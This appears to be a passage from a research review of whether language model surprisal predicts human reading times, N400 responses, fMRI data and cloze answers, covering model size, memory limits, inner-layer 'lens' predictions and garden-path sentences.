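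This is among the strongest results in favor of limiting context, but the "full" context was only the current sentence, which averaged 18 words in the English data. The improvement must therefore come from weakening the influence of words within the sentence, not from forgetting a name mentioned pages earlier. Kuribayashi and colleagues also note that removing context flattens a model's probabilities, so flattening them in some other way might have a similar effect.

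Cutting off context imitates forgetting only crudely, and models are still trained with the full context. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) tried building a preference for recent words into training. They trained small two-layer models on about 2.1 billion tokens, the amount at which fit had peaked, and subtracted from the attention scores a penalty that grew with distance. The penalty grew faster in some attention heads than in others, which simulated different rates of forgetting.

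Across six English datasets, training with the penalty raised the total log-likelihood gain from 2,149 to 2,553. Adding the penalty only after training slightly reduced the gain. The model trained with the penalty also had a lower perplexity than the ordinary model, so worse text prediction can't explain its better fit to reading times. But about 60% of the improvement came from the data on the Agatha Christie novel, and the Dundee results barely changed.

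### When forgetting makes the fit worse

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, got the opposite result. They trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words, much of it speech or text suitable for children. Half of the models had a form of forgetting in which attention to the last few words was unaffected, but attention to earlier words faded with distance. Each forgetting model was paired with one that had no forgetting but the same starting values and order of training text. Each main comparison used ten pairs.

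The forgetting models predicted text slightly better than otherwise identical models without forgetting, and scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher on a test of English grammar. But they predicted reading times worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee, with either amount of training text.

Training on more text than a person encounters cannot explain this, because 10 million words is about what a child hears in the first few years. Memorizing rare words does not seem to explain it either. The earlier account predicts that models will systematically underestimate how long people spend on rare words. The forgetting models' extra errors were concentrated on those words, but these errors were not systematic underestimates.

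The conflict with Clark and colleagues' results remains unresolved. Thamma and Heilbron suggest that Clark and colleagues' penalties cover longer distances than human working memory. They also suggest that the penalties are harder to compare with working memory because they differ between heads and can change during training. But Clark and colleagues set their penalties by a fixed formula, and some of their models improved even when every head had the same penalty. The two groups also used very different amounts and kinds of training text. On Natural Stories, which both groups tested, one kind of forgetting helped and the other hurt, so it is too strong to claim that human-like forgetting generally makes models more like human readers.

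### What the eyes can wait for

Michaelov and Levy argue in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about neighboring words. They first point out that the average gaze duration is generally under 250 milliseconds, while programming an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds and the movement itself takes up to 40.

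Suppose a reader looks at two consecutive words for 250 milliseconds each. The reader must start planning the eye movement away from the second word no later than about 430 milliseconds after landing on the first (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450). The N400 response to the first word, which occurs between about 300 and 500 milliseconds, is still under way at that point. Researchers associate the N400 with activating a word's meaning, and later brain responses with fitting that meaning into the sentence. So the time spent on the second word can hardly depend on a complete interpretation of everything before it, but a prediction based on the last word or two only requires the reader to have recognized those words.

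But this argument applies only to readers' use of the most recent word. By the time readers reach "Tupelo", they have had plenty of time to process "Elvis". Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context can affect reading, but they expect its effect to be hard to detect in ordinary coherent text. The argument is also about eye movements, but the decline appears in self-paced reading too.

Their first experiment used 2,449 words from Provo, with n-gram counts from collections of tens of billions to trillions of tokens. The correlation with reading times was highest for the frequency of single words and of bigrams, pairs of a word and the one before it, and it fell as n-grams got longer. Counting bigrams in a larger collection did not reduce their correlation with reading times, even though the largest collections contain far more text than any person could read. This is hard to reconcile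 with the idea that too much training text worsens the fit by itself. The fit seems to depend on which statistics a model extracts from the text.

Next, the researchers took saved copies of neural models from successive stages of training and computed two correlations for each copy. The first was between the copy's surprisals and bigram surprisals, which measures how much the copy resembles a bigram model. The second was between the copy's surprisals and people's reading times. The researchers then measured how closely the two correlations moved together from copy to copy.

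They did this for three families of models, on Provo and on GECO, which contains eye-tracking data from 14 people reading the Agatha Christie novel. The correlation between resemblance to bigrams and fit to gaze duration was between 0.97 and 0.99 in all six combinations of model family and dataset. Resemblance to word frequencies predicted fit less reliably, with a correlation of only 0.38 for the Pythia models on the novel.

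The correlation of 0.99 means that the models' similarity to readers rises and falls at almost the same points in training as their similarity to bigram models. It does not mean that bigrams explain 99% of reading times. Anything else that peaks at the same stage, such as having about as much factual knowledge as a typical reader, could produce a similar correlation. At their best, the neural models also correlated slightly more strongly with reading times than the n-grams did, so they captured something that the n-gram counts did not.

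The n-gram account suggests a different explanation for the results of the context experiments. A shorter context might improve the fit to reading times because it makes a model's predictions more local, whether or not human memory works that way. Kuribayashi and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, suggesting that eye movements may reflect only the local and shallow parts of understanding a sentence.

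### Have large models lost human expectations or exceeded them?

The sentence about Elvis could help separate these explanations. If factual knowledge matters, people who know his birthplace should read "Tupelo" faster than people who don't. If gaze duration depends only on local word statistics, knowing the fact should make little difference, because "of Tupelo" is a rare pair of words for everyone. People who know the fact would still fill in "Tupelo" in a cloze task.

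A made-up fact would separate the effect of memory from that of knowledge. If a story says at the start that its heroine comes from an invented town, the model can't have learned the town's name in training. The gap between model and reader should then widen as more text separates the two mentions of the town. Oh and Linzen call for experiments on both knowledge and memory, with questionnaires about what readers know and texts that require them to recall a list or a character's name.

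If large models fit reading times worse because they know or remember more than readers do, removing the excess should improve the fit. Limiting the context they could use largely worked, and the largest GPT-2 then fit reading times almost as well as the smallest, without retraining. There is less evidence that removing facts would help. Oh and Linzen propose editing models to remove facts that most readers lack, but the reader-matching experiment added specialist knowledge to a small model and did not remove any from a large one.

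On the n-gram account, the predictions of large models have moved away from the statistics that guide eye movements, but those statistics may not reflect everything a reader expects. With more time, a reader might make predictions much closer to those of a large model. If so, better models should keep improving the fit to measures that capture more of a sentence's meaning, even as the fit to gaze duration declines.

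Thamma and Heilbron's forgetting models are the hardest to describe as superhuman. They were trained on a modest amount of text and had a deliberately weakened memory, yet they predicted text better, and reading times worse, than matching models without the weakened memory. "Lost" may be the better word for them, because they seem to have learned different expectations, not just more accurate ones. What changed in those expectations is still unknown.

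## Brain responses, word guesses and the inner layers of large models

If readers' eyes move on before they have fully worked out what a word means, better language models might predict a slower measure better even where they no longer predict reading times better. One such measure is the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, found that the statistics language models learn from text predicted the size of the N400 better than people's own cloze guesses did. *The more human-like the language model, the more surprisal is the best predictor of N400 amplitude* compared 43 transformers, and the two that predicted the N400 best, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, each have at least 6 billion parameters. In Oh and Schuler's comparison, the model in each family that best predicted reading times had about 125 million.

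### The same models on two measures

Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, tested both measures with the same models. They took Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at stages of training from zero to 300 billion tokens. With the models' surprisals, they predicted N400 sizes from nine published studies and reading times from four datasets. The turning point was again at about two billion tokens, but after it the two measures went in opposite directions:

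| Measure | First two billion tokens | After two billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times | Fit improved with training | Fit worsened with training and with model size |
| N400 | Fit stayed poor | Fit improved with training and with model size |

The statistical evidence is also stronger for the N400 trends. The effects of size and training on the fit to the N400 had p-values of 0.0001 or less, compared with about 0.03 for reading times. Michaelov and Bergen presented the work as a conference poster, and its abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much better the largest models fit the N400.

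Michaelov and Bergen link the turning point to what the models learn at each stage. On standard language benchmarks, the models improve most at simple next-word prediction during the first two billion tokens of training. After that, they get better at producing text that makes sense as a whole. The researchers suggest that reading times may depend more on surface statistics, and the N400 more on meaning.

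Given the unfinished sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a bigram model predicts the next word from "a" alone, so it gives "hive" the same low probability as after any other "a". A model that has learned to use the word "bees" gives "hive" a much higher probability. If eye movements mostly follow local statistics, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* proposes, and the N400 follows the meaning of the sentence so far, the second model could predict the N400 better and gaze durations worse.

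### The sentences differ too

The opposite trends could come from the sentences used rather than from how responses were measured. Researchers who study the N400 usually write their own sentences and control how predictable the final word is, while the large reading-time datasets use connected text such as stories and newspaper articles.

An earlier comparison suggests that they do, at least in part. In *Revenge of the Fallen*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested 14 models of three designs, all trained on the same text, on six N400 datasets and six behavioral ones. Larger models fit four of the N400 datasets significantly better but four of the behavioral datasets significantly worse, including response times in the Maze task, where readers choose between two possible next words.

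One behavioral dataset, from Brothers and Kuperberg's self-paced reading experiment, showed the opposite pattern, with lower-perplexity models fitting people better. This dataset also differs from the others in using raw rather than log-transformed reading times and in adding up the times for three words. But Michaelov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Brothers and Kuperberg wrote their sentences to vary in predictability, as N400 researchers do.

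This is only one dataset and 14 models, but it shows that models that predict text better can also fit self-paced reading times better. It also weakens the later N400 result as evidence about meaning. The six N400 datasets are all among the nine that Michaelov and Bergen used in 2026, and their four reading-time datasets all consist of connected text. Their comparison of N400 responses with reading times therefore changes both the measure and the kind of sentence.

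### Brain scans go the way of reading times

In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Yi-Chien Lin and William Schuler found that larger models do not predict brain scans better, which suggests that the dividing line does not run between brain and behavior. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on two sets of scans covering the brain areas that respond to language. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by several seconds.

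The first set came from 78 people listening to a recording of the Natural Stories texts, with one measurement every two seconds. Several words can fall within two seconds, so Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds, using a standard curve for how blood oxygen rises and falls. The second set came from two experiments, in which eight people read 384 sentences and six people read 243. It has one value for each person and sentence, which the researchers predicted from the surprisal of the sentence's last word.

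On both sets, surprisal from larger models predicted the scans significantly worse. The trend was looser than for reading times, perhaps because brain scans are much noisier. When the researchers averaged the scans over participants, the decline remained significant for the stories but not for the separate sentences. Oh, Clark and Schuler had earlier tested fewer models on the story data and found no trend in either direction. So the evidence for a decline is reasonable for the stories but weak for the separate sentences, each of which was represented by a single word.

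The N400 and fMRI results don't necessarily conflict. The fMRI participants heard or read connected passages, as people do in most reading-time studies, so the kind of text could again explain the difference. Or fMRI may be too slow to separate recognizing a word from later fitting it into the sentence. Either way, better language models don't automatically predict brain responses better.

### One predictor or thousands

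Several well-known studies seem to contradict Lin and Schuler. In 2021, for example, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted text better also predicted brain activity better. But they used the model's internal representation of the text, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called a vector, instead of surprisal. They then fitted a regression with a separate coefficient for each number.

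Surprisal gives the regression one number per word, whatever the model's size. A vector gives it more numbers as the model grows, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 9,216 in the 66-billion-parameter OPT. A larger model could therefore do better just because the regression has more predictors. In the second fMRI dataset, each person's regression had only about 308 sentences to fit in one experiment and 195 in the other, which is fewer than the number of predictors from even the smallest GPT-2.

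Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, measured how much of larger models' improvement in prediction comes from vector size alone. They first reproduced the usual result with vectors from 25 trained models. Larger models predicted significantly better on three of five datasets, two of reading times and one of fMRI. They then repeated the test with untrained Pythia models, whose parameters were all still random. Larger models again did better, on four of the five datasets and at every network depth they tested.

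Untrained networks can help predict the human data because their vectors still depend on the input words. A random network scrambles information about the current word, the words before it and their positions, but does not erase it. With thousands of scrambled combinations to choose from, a regression can find some that correlate with the human data. Larger networks provide more combinations.

Lin and colleagues compared each trained model with an untrained version of it to see what training added. The advantage of training shrank as the models grew, and on most of the datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. Schrimpf and colleagues had also compared trained and untrained models. According to Lin and colleagues, that earlier study reported no results for models of this type above 1.6 billion parameters and did not examine how the difference changed with size. Another group selected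 the same number of units from every network, to keep the number of predictors equal, and found no trend with size.

Surprisal tests whether a model's expectations about the next word correspond to the human measurement. With vectors, a regression can draw on any information in the network to predict that measurement, including information the model barely uses for its own prediction. A good fit from vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model expects what people expect.

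### Filling in the blank

Cloze responses measure people's expectations more directly than blood oxygen does, because participants write down the word they think comes next. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished English sentences. At least 100 people had completed each sentence, and most of the sentences were seven to ten words long. Psycholinguists had written them for experiments, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

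Larger models generally ranked the possible answers more like people did. For the sentence about bees, people's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The five most likely continuations from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, these were replaced by "colony" and what was probably the beginning of "wasp". Larger models also depended less on short runs of words. The correlation between a model's predictions and those of a 5-gram model was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

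But even the best model, a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, matched people's guesses poorly. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with people's cloze probabilities. When three quarters of the participants gave the same word, the model assigned that word a probability of only about 0.25 on average. When the model split a word into pieces, Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first piece. If anything, this should have made the model's probabilities too high, because different words can begin with the same piece. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the words people had given did not remove most of the shortfall.

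This seems to be the opposite of Oh and Linzen's complaint that large models' predictions are too concentrated. The cloze task may explain part of the difference, because it asks people for one word rather than the probability of each possible word. Suppose that 100 people all think "hive" has a 40% chance of coming next, and "nest" and "wasp" 30% each. If they all write down the most likely word, the cloze probability of "hive" is 100%. A model that assigned the same probabilities as these people would give "hive" 40%, and would seem to underestimate it badly. Real participants don't all answer this way, since the task does produce a spread of answers, but some tendency to give the best guess would create a gap like the one Jacobs and Grobol found.

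This problem affects the order of the guesses less than their probabilities, so the improvement with size is the more secure result. But Jacobs and Grobol did not test models above 2.8 billion parameters, and the match to people declined somewhat in the last part of training. The improvement on cloze could still reverse in larger models.

The sentences may help explain why cloze and reading times disagree. A large model can make little use of obscure facts or an exact memory of earlier pages when it reads a short sentence about bees. Participants can also take as long as they like to think of a word, so they can use the whole sentence.

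### Reading a prediction from an inner layer

All the surprisals so far came from the models' final output. To produce that output, a transformer starts with a vector for the current word, and each layer in turn adjusts the vector using information from earlier words. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large table of learned numbers, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

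The "logit lens" applies that last conversion early. It takes the vector from an inner layer, skips all the remaining layers and treats the vector as if it were the final one:

P(word | context, layer) = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, norm rescales it for the output stage, and W is the model's own table of learned numbers. The result is that layer's probability for every possible next word, and so a surprisal for each word.

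One weakness is that inner layers may store information in a form that the output stage cannot read well. The "tuned lens" tries to correct for this with a simple adjustment for each layer, trained to bring the layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Neither lens uses human data. The available tuned lenses may work poorly, however. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, note that the method's developers now describe the lenses they released as severely undertrained.

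Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both lenses to test whether large models contain predictions that fit data from human readers better than their final predictions do. They tested 21 models, from the 14-million-parameter Pythia to the 66-billion-parameter OPT, on 15 sets of human data. The table shows some of the gains in fit with the logit lens, averaged over the models. Each column covers a fifth of the layers, from earliest to latest, and numbers are comparable only within a row.

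| Human data | 1st fifth | 2nd fifth | 3rd fifth | 4th fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, Maze task | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.49 | 17.75 | 17.41 | 15.13 | 10.44 |
| Constructed sentences, N400 | 0.85 | 3.31 | 9.87 | 23.22 | 27.72 |
| Sentences from novels, N400 | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
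| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 7.37 | 12.11 | 15.31 | 15.82 | 15.75 |

The first two rows are the most informative because both cover the same text. For self-paced reading, surprisals from the earliest layers improved the prediction more than three times as much as surprisals from the last fifth of the layers. For the Maze task, surprisals from the latest layers improved it almost 20 times as much as those from the earliest.

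Kuribayashi and colleagues connect this to timing, suggesting that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slow ones. In self-paced reading, people can press the key before they finish processing a word and catch up later. In the Maze task, they can't move on until they have chosen the right word, so the response time should include more of the work of understanding it. The N400 also comes later than the typical eye movement to the next word.

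### The exceptions

The last two rows of the table don't fit that pattern. For the N400 to sentences from novels, the earliest layers did best with the logit lens, but the latest did best with the tuned lens. For filler sentences, which experimenters mix in among the sentences they are studying, the later layers did better with both lenses, on both self-paced reading and gaze durations. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that sentence complexity may matter. The pattern also did not clearly extend to other measures they explored, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) found that later layers did better where the grammar was difficult.

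The measure and the sentences therefore both seem to matter, as they did in the comparisons of model size. One dataset tests the effect of the measure more cleanly because it contains eye movements and N400 responses recorded from the same people at the same time. Early layers predicted gaze durations best (a gain of 34.84 in the first fifth against 9.75 in the last), while layers in the middle or somewhat later predicted the N400 best. But the gains for the N400 were tiny, never more than 0.34 with either lens.

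Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested whether the difference between fast and slow measures could come from where in the sentence the words appear. Many N400 studies record responses only to the last word of each sentence, where readers may pause to take in the whole sentence. The difference remained when they restricted the other measures to words at the ends of sentences and clauses.

Surprisals from early layers correlated most strongly with those of a simple bigram model, while surprisals from later layers came closer to the final output of the largest OPT. Using inner layers reduced errors in predicting gaze durations most for long and rare words, whose difficulty large models underestimate. An early layer may predict gaze durations well because the network has not yet applied most of its learned knowledge or the preceding text. If so, it could do this without representing readers'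 expectations as such.

### Are larger models more human-like inside?

Kuribayashi and colleagues found that when they used the best layer of each model, larger models on average fit human data as well as smaller ones did, or better. They argue that the familiar decline in fit as models get larger comes from looking only at the last layer.

The Maze data for Natural Stories are the main exception. Larger models fit them worse even with the best layer, although late layers fit much better than early ones. Using a deeper layer therefore doesn't have the same effect as using a larger model, even though both tend to predict text better. Results were also mixed for gaze durations in 13 languages. With multilingual models, a layer before the last fit best in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still did worse in several languages.

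In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tested whether early layers had the same advantage, using both surprisals and whole vectors as predictors. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual network with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters, and their eye-tracking data covered English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. They measured how much each kind of predictor reduced the squared error in predicted reading times compared with a baseline regression.

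On the English Provo passages, vectors from the second layer reduced the error for gaze duration by 57, compared with 40 for ordinary surprisal. For total reading time, which includes later returns to a word, surprisal reduced the error by 291 and the vectors by 198. In a second English dataset, the vectors did better on total reading time as well, so the results don't divide neatly between early and late measures. In all four other languages, surprisal did better than the vectors on gaze duration.

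Surprisals from the logit lens usually worked best when taken from the last two layers, even for English gaze durations, where Kuribayashi and colleagues had found an advantage for early layers. Tsipidi and colleagues point out that smaller models in the earlier study also tended to do best at later layers. Model size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since about 80% of the inner layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model in that study beat the final layer of every OPT model tested on the Dundee data. Tsipidi and colleagues did not compare their results with untrained networks, which they said they lacked the resources to run. Their regressions penalized large coefficients, which limits the harm from having too many predictors, but some of the vectors' success could still come from information that an untrained network would also provide.

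### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Researchers can compare the human data with probabilities from many inner layers but only one final layer, so an inner layer may fit well by luck. Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues selected the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, then scored it on the data used to select it. Tsipidi and colleagues also reported, for each measure, whichever of the 24 layers had the lowest error.

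Picking the best layer favors large models because they have more layers. Suppose all layers fit readers equally well, but chance adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to each layer's score. The best of 12 layers, the number in the smallest GPT-2, will on average score about 1.6 points too high. The best of 64, the number in the largest OPT, will score about 2.3 points too high. Neighboring layers make similar predictions, so the real bias should be smaller, but it still favors large models.

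The table above averages over whole groups of layers and many models, so the difference between early and late layers does not depend on selecting the best layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues also counted how many inner layers of each large model beat the best final layer in its family. With the logit lens, the share was typically around 80%, but it was lower for some models, and on the Dundee data no inner layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia beat that final layer. The claim that larger models fit better is more vulnerable to selection effects because it relies on the single best layer of each model.

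The direct way to test the objection is to choose the layer on some texts and score it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, did this with 12 newer models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used the eye movements of people reading 12 encyclopedia-style texts in English as a second language, and compared the quarter of participants with the largest English vocabularies to the quarter with the smallest. For each model and group, they found the layer that best predicted gaze durations on 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until every text had served as the test.

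The chosen layer beat the final one in 21 of 24 comparisons, so the advantage of inner layers does not come just from picking the best layer after seeing the results. But the advantage is small. For readers with small vocabularies, a regression using only word length and frequency had an average error of 0.0896 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 9% of the gaze duration. The final layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reduced this to 0.0889, and the chosen inner layer reduced it to 0.0867. No other model showed a larger improvement over its final layer.

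These results give less support to the claim about size. With the layer chosen on other texts, the largest Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were the best in their families for both groups of readers. The smallest OLMo 2 model was also the best in its family for both groups, while the smallest Gemma 3 model was best for one group and tied for best for the other. Larger models were not consistently better, though the differences are slight and Hayakawa and Saggion did not set out to test the effect of size.

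The best depth also varied slightly with the reader's vocabulary. In 10 of the 12 models, surprisal's power to predict gaze duration lay deeper in the network for people with smaller vocabularies. The average shift was only 2.4% of the network's depth. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that these readers may turn to the context sooner when they meet a difficult word.

Riccio and Maturo also chose the best inner layer without looking at the test data, but they used it as a control. They wanted to know whether how a model reaches a prediction provides any further information. They calculated each word's surprisal at every layer and then the average depth at which it changed, giving more weight to larger changes. In an invented four-layer network, one word's surprisal might go from 12 bits to 6, 4, 4 and 4, and another's from 12 to 12, 10, 10 and 4. Both end at 4 bits, but on a scale from 0 at the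 bottom of the network to 1 at the top, the average depth of the change is 0.19 for the first word and 0.75 for the second.

Across eight English datasets and ten models, people read words that the models settled in later layers more slowly than equally surprising words settled in earlier ones, and they also slowed down on the next word. Putting the layers in random order removed the effect, and untrained networks did not produce it. But knowing the layer at which a word settled improved predictions of reading times only about 2% as much as final-layer surprisal did. Nearly all of that gain came from one dataset for the GPT-2 models and from another for Pythia. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, though it was still larger than the gain from shuffled layers.

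If the effect is real, it bears on Levy's claim that a system's inner representations matter for reading difficulty only through its final probabilities. One explanation Riccio and Maturo offer, which leaves the claim intact, is that no single layer matches the reader's probabilities and tracking how the prediction changes across layers improves the estimate. The other explanation is that a prediction that takes a network more computation also takes a person more time, even when the word is equally probable. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability fixed.

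## Garden-path sentences and whether surprisal theory can be tested

If a word's difficulty depends only on its probability, each bit of surprisal should add the same amount of reading time in every sentence. Garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a structure that a later word rules out, are a hard test of that prediction. They slow readers down a great deal, but they are rare in ordinary text, so a model can fail badly on them and still score well on novels and newspapers.

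### One sentence, word by word

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) includes a test sentence that begins "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". After "The girl fed", most readers assume that the girl is giving food to someone, although the words could also mean "The girl who was fed". The next two words fit both meanings, because "the lamb" could be an animal or a meal. But "remained" fits only the second meaning. A reader who has settled on the first already has a complete sentence, with no place for another verb.

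To measure what this costs, researchers also time people reading "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", where the extra words prevent the mistake. The garden-path effect is the difference in reading time for the same words in the two versions. In Huang and colleagues' self-paced reading data, the effect for sentences of this type was largest one word late. People took 202 milliseconds longer on the word in the position of "relatively". Over all three words, the slowdown came to more than 300 milliseconds, according to Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*

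Surprisal theory explains the slowdown without a special mechanism. Suppose that after "lamb" a reader gives the correct structure a probability of 1/64, and that "remained" would have a probability of 1/16 if that structure were certain. The probability of "remained" is then 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal. In the comparison sentence the structure is already certain, so the word has only 4 bits. The extra 6 bits should account for the whole garden-path effect.

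Those numbers are invented, but the real ones are of a similar size. GPT-2's surprisal for the three words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. Timkey and colleagues calculate a slowdown of roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, which predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds here. A 300-millisecond slowdown would need 150 extra bits, which would make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable than in the comparison sentence.

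The older explanation, reanalysis, is that readers keep only one or a few structures in mind and drop the rest. When "remained" turns up, they have to go back and build the structure they dropped, which takes extra time unrelated to the word's probability.

### Learning the exchange rate on ordinary sentences

Earlier simulations had shown that a word is less predictable when it resolves a garden path than when it appears in an unambiguous sentence. Supporters of surprisal theory took this as a success. But the theory also predicts how much readers should slow down at that word, and *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) tested that prediction.

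Van Schijndel and Linzen used the experiments' filler sentences, which contained none of the garden paths under study, to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to ordinary reading. With a model trained on Wikipedia, each bit added 1.1 milliseconds to the next word, 0.37 to the one after that and 0.39 to the third, or about 2 milliseconds in all. They then applied these rates to the model's surprisals for the garden-path sentences.

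The reading times came from 224 people for two types of garden path and 73 people for a third. The average slowdowns over three words were 15, 28 and 22 milliseconds. The researchers used two LSTMs, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue, in case Wikipedia's long sentences had made the first model too tolerant of unusual grammar. Both models predicted slowdowns for all three types, but much smaller ones than readers showed.

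A wrong conversion rate from surprisal to reading time cannot be the only problem. People slowed down by 28 milliseconds on sentences like "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset" and by 15 milliseconds on sentences like "The employees understood the contract would be changed". The models' surprisals predicted a slightly larger effect for the second type, and no single conversion rate can reverse that order.

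The ambiguity also affected the models' predictions. Like people, the Wikipedia model followed the wrong structure, predicting a comma or a preposition where the next verb was about to appear. Both models regularly gave words more than 18 bits of surprisal, so they could assign very low probabilities.

### Two thousand readers

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 people and seven constructions. Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 fillers, with only four test sentences of each kind, so that people would not get used to them. The three types of garden path shared the same critical words:

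| Ambiguous sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Extra time on the word after "remained" |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

(The times are averages over 24 sentences of each type.)

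GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds for the first type. For the third, the real slowdown was about ten times the predicted one. The models also predicted similar slowdowns for all three types, although people's actual slowdowns differed greatly. Within each type, surprisal explained at most about half of the explainable differences between sentences.

The other constructions included subject-verb disagreement, which is not a garden path. Verbs that disagreed with their subjects, as in "the doctors stops working", slowed people by 57 milliseconds, about seven times the predicted amount. This slowdown was smaller than those for the first two garden paths, even though rereading cannot make the sentence grammatical. That fits the idea that the large slowdowns come from repairing a structure, though Huang and colleagues note that readers may also have dismissed the error as a typo.

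Many readers never corrected their initial misreading. Huang and colleagues followed some sentences with questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", and readers answered only 44% of the questions about the "fed" sentences correctly. Reading times show that a word was difficult, but not how the reader finally interpreted the sentence.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-2, an old model, and their argument that better models would also fail was only indirect. It relied on the finding that better predictors fit ordinary reading times worse. Timkey et al. (2026) provide stronger evidence from an eye-tracking experiment, comparing the reading of 368 people with 409 sets of surprisals from different models. Surprisal came close to predicting the early effects of a garden path. But garden paths also made people reread more, and surprisal did not explain that increase. Self-paced reading hides earlier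 words, so readers who want to look back can only stop and think, which may partly explain why garden-path effects are so large in self-paced experiments.

The shortfall also appears in the Maze task, though it seems easier to close there. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) reports that GPT-2 matched people on 90% of the tests when the researchers multiplied its predictions by 4. Two other networks needed factors of 11 and 23. The researchers thought a better model might still close the gap without a separate stage of reanalysis.

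One way to try to close the gap is to give grammar more weight. A word can be improbable because its grammatical category is unexpected or because the particular word is, and readers may be more sensitive to the first. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) weighted the two separately. The predicted garden-path effects grew but remained far too small.

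### Do models keep too many structures in play?

Surprisal might also be lower for models than for people because models keep track of more structures at once. A person who has dropped the correct structure should find "remained" close to impossible, while the word should be only unlikely for a model that still gives that structure a low probability. Timkey and colleagues tested this on the same garden-path data.

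The structures GPT-2 is tracking are hard to count, so the researchers used networks that predict a sentence's words and grammatical structure together. After each word, a search procedure kept only the most probable structures, and the researchers varied how many it kept from 1 to 1,000. They trained 20 such networks, using two collections of text and two ways of building up a sentence's structure.

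The predicted effects were largest when the networks kept between about 2 and 10 structures, which fits the hypothesis. They were smallest with one, because a single structure was often so poor that "remained" was surprising in the comparison sentence as well. But no setting came close to the human slowdown. Timkey and colleagues then deleted every structure compatible with the correct reading, and the predicted slowdown was still far too small. Even with only wrong structures left, the networks gave too much probability to a word that is ungrammatical under them.

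The same networks predicted reading times on the filler sentences better when they kept more structures. If people have a fixed limit of a few structures, the networks should have predicted better when they kept fewer. Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation needs something beyond surprisal, such as reanalysis. Their results are strong evidence against this limit on memory, but readers' expectations could differ from a model's in many other ways.

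### A model trained to be surprised

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any language model could produce the right surprisals. They tried to make one by training GPT-2 further on Huang and colleagues' reading times.

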